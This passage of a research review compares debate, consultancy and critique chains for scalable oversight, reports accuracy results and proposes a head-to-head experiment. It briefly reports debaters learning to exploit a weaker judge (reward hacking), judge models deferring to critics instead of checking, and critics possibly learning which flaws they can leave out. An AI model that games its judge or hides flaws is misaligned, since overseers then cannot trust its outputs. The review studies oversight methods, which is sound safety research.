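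Debate corrected more people than it misled, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate scores are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be no better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, so its accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50% even if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing.

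Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related topic after the debate, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They present this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the difference was not significant in their test.

The clearest gain came from groups of judges. When several people voted and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Language models gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When identical models discussed a debate as a panel, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

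### One critique or several rounds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two methods. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the full debate, the proposer and critic also reply to each other. In a shorter version, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first statement, which is a C1, and the judge's verdict is the simplest possible C2.

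The baseline was a proposer that defends its solution without a critic. Debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. The gain came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The true rejection rate rose by 7 to 10 points, while the false rejection rate barely changed.

The replies added no measurable benefit. For the three pairs that benefited, the short version and the full debate led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique provides most of the benefit with less computation. This agrees with the exam results for critique chains, where most of the gain also came at the first level.

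The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than their judges at recognising correct solutions, and the judges mostly stopped checking. In a sample of correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It reported what the critique said, much as people do when they defer to a capable model. With only five pairs, this explanation is a promising hypothesis. The study also didn't train any model on the verdicts, so it cannot show whether replies help when debaters learn from the outcome.

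A less adversarial exchange may help the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A critique chain might show the same pattern, since its critics do not compete either.

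Debate's reward should matter most during training. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026) for the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Wen and colleagues did not train a model with rewards from a critique chain, so there is no comparable result for chains.

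### A head-to-head test

None of these studies runs a comparative chain and a debate on the same questions. Wen and colleagues compare their chain only with votes. Elasky and colleagues use one critic, who can agree or disagree but does not judge another critic.

A fair test could compare a C3 chain with a debate with simultaneous turns, so that each judge reads six texts of the same length by the same model. Both would start from the same two answers. In the chain, new writers could choose any answer, while in the debate the two original writers would defend their own answers and try to win. As a control, another group of judges would read six independent answers. If the two methods gave different verdicts on a fifth of the questions, the test would need about 600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of five percentage points.

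The overall score could hide opposite effects, so the researchers should report results separately for three kinds of question. When both opening answers are wrong, the chain should do better because its critics can propose a third answer. When one answer comes with a persuasive false argument, debate should do better because the other debater replies to it. When a writer deliberately spreads a flaw through a long solution, both methods might fail.

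The researchers should then train models using each method's verdicts as rewards and repeat the test. If debate's advantage is that it penalizes omissions, that advantage may appear only after critics have learned which flaws they can safely leave out.
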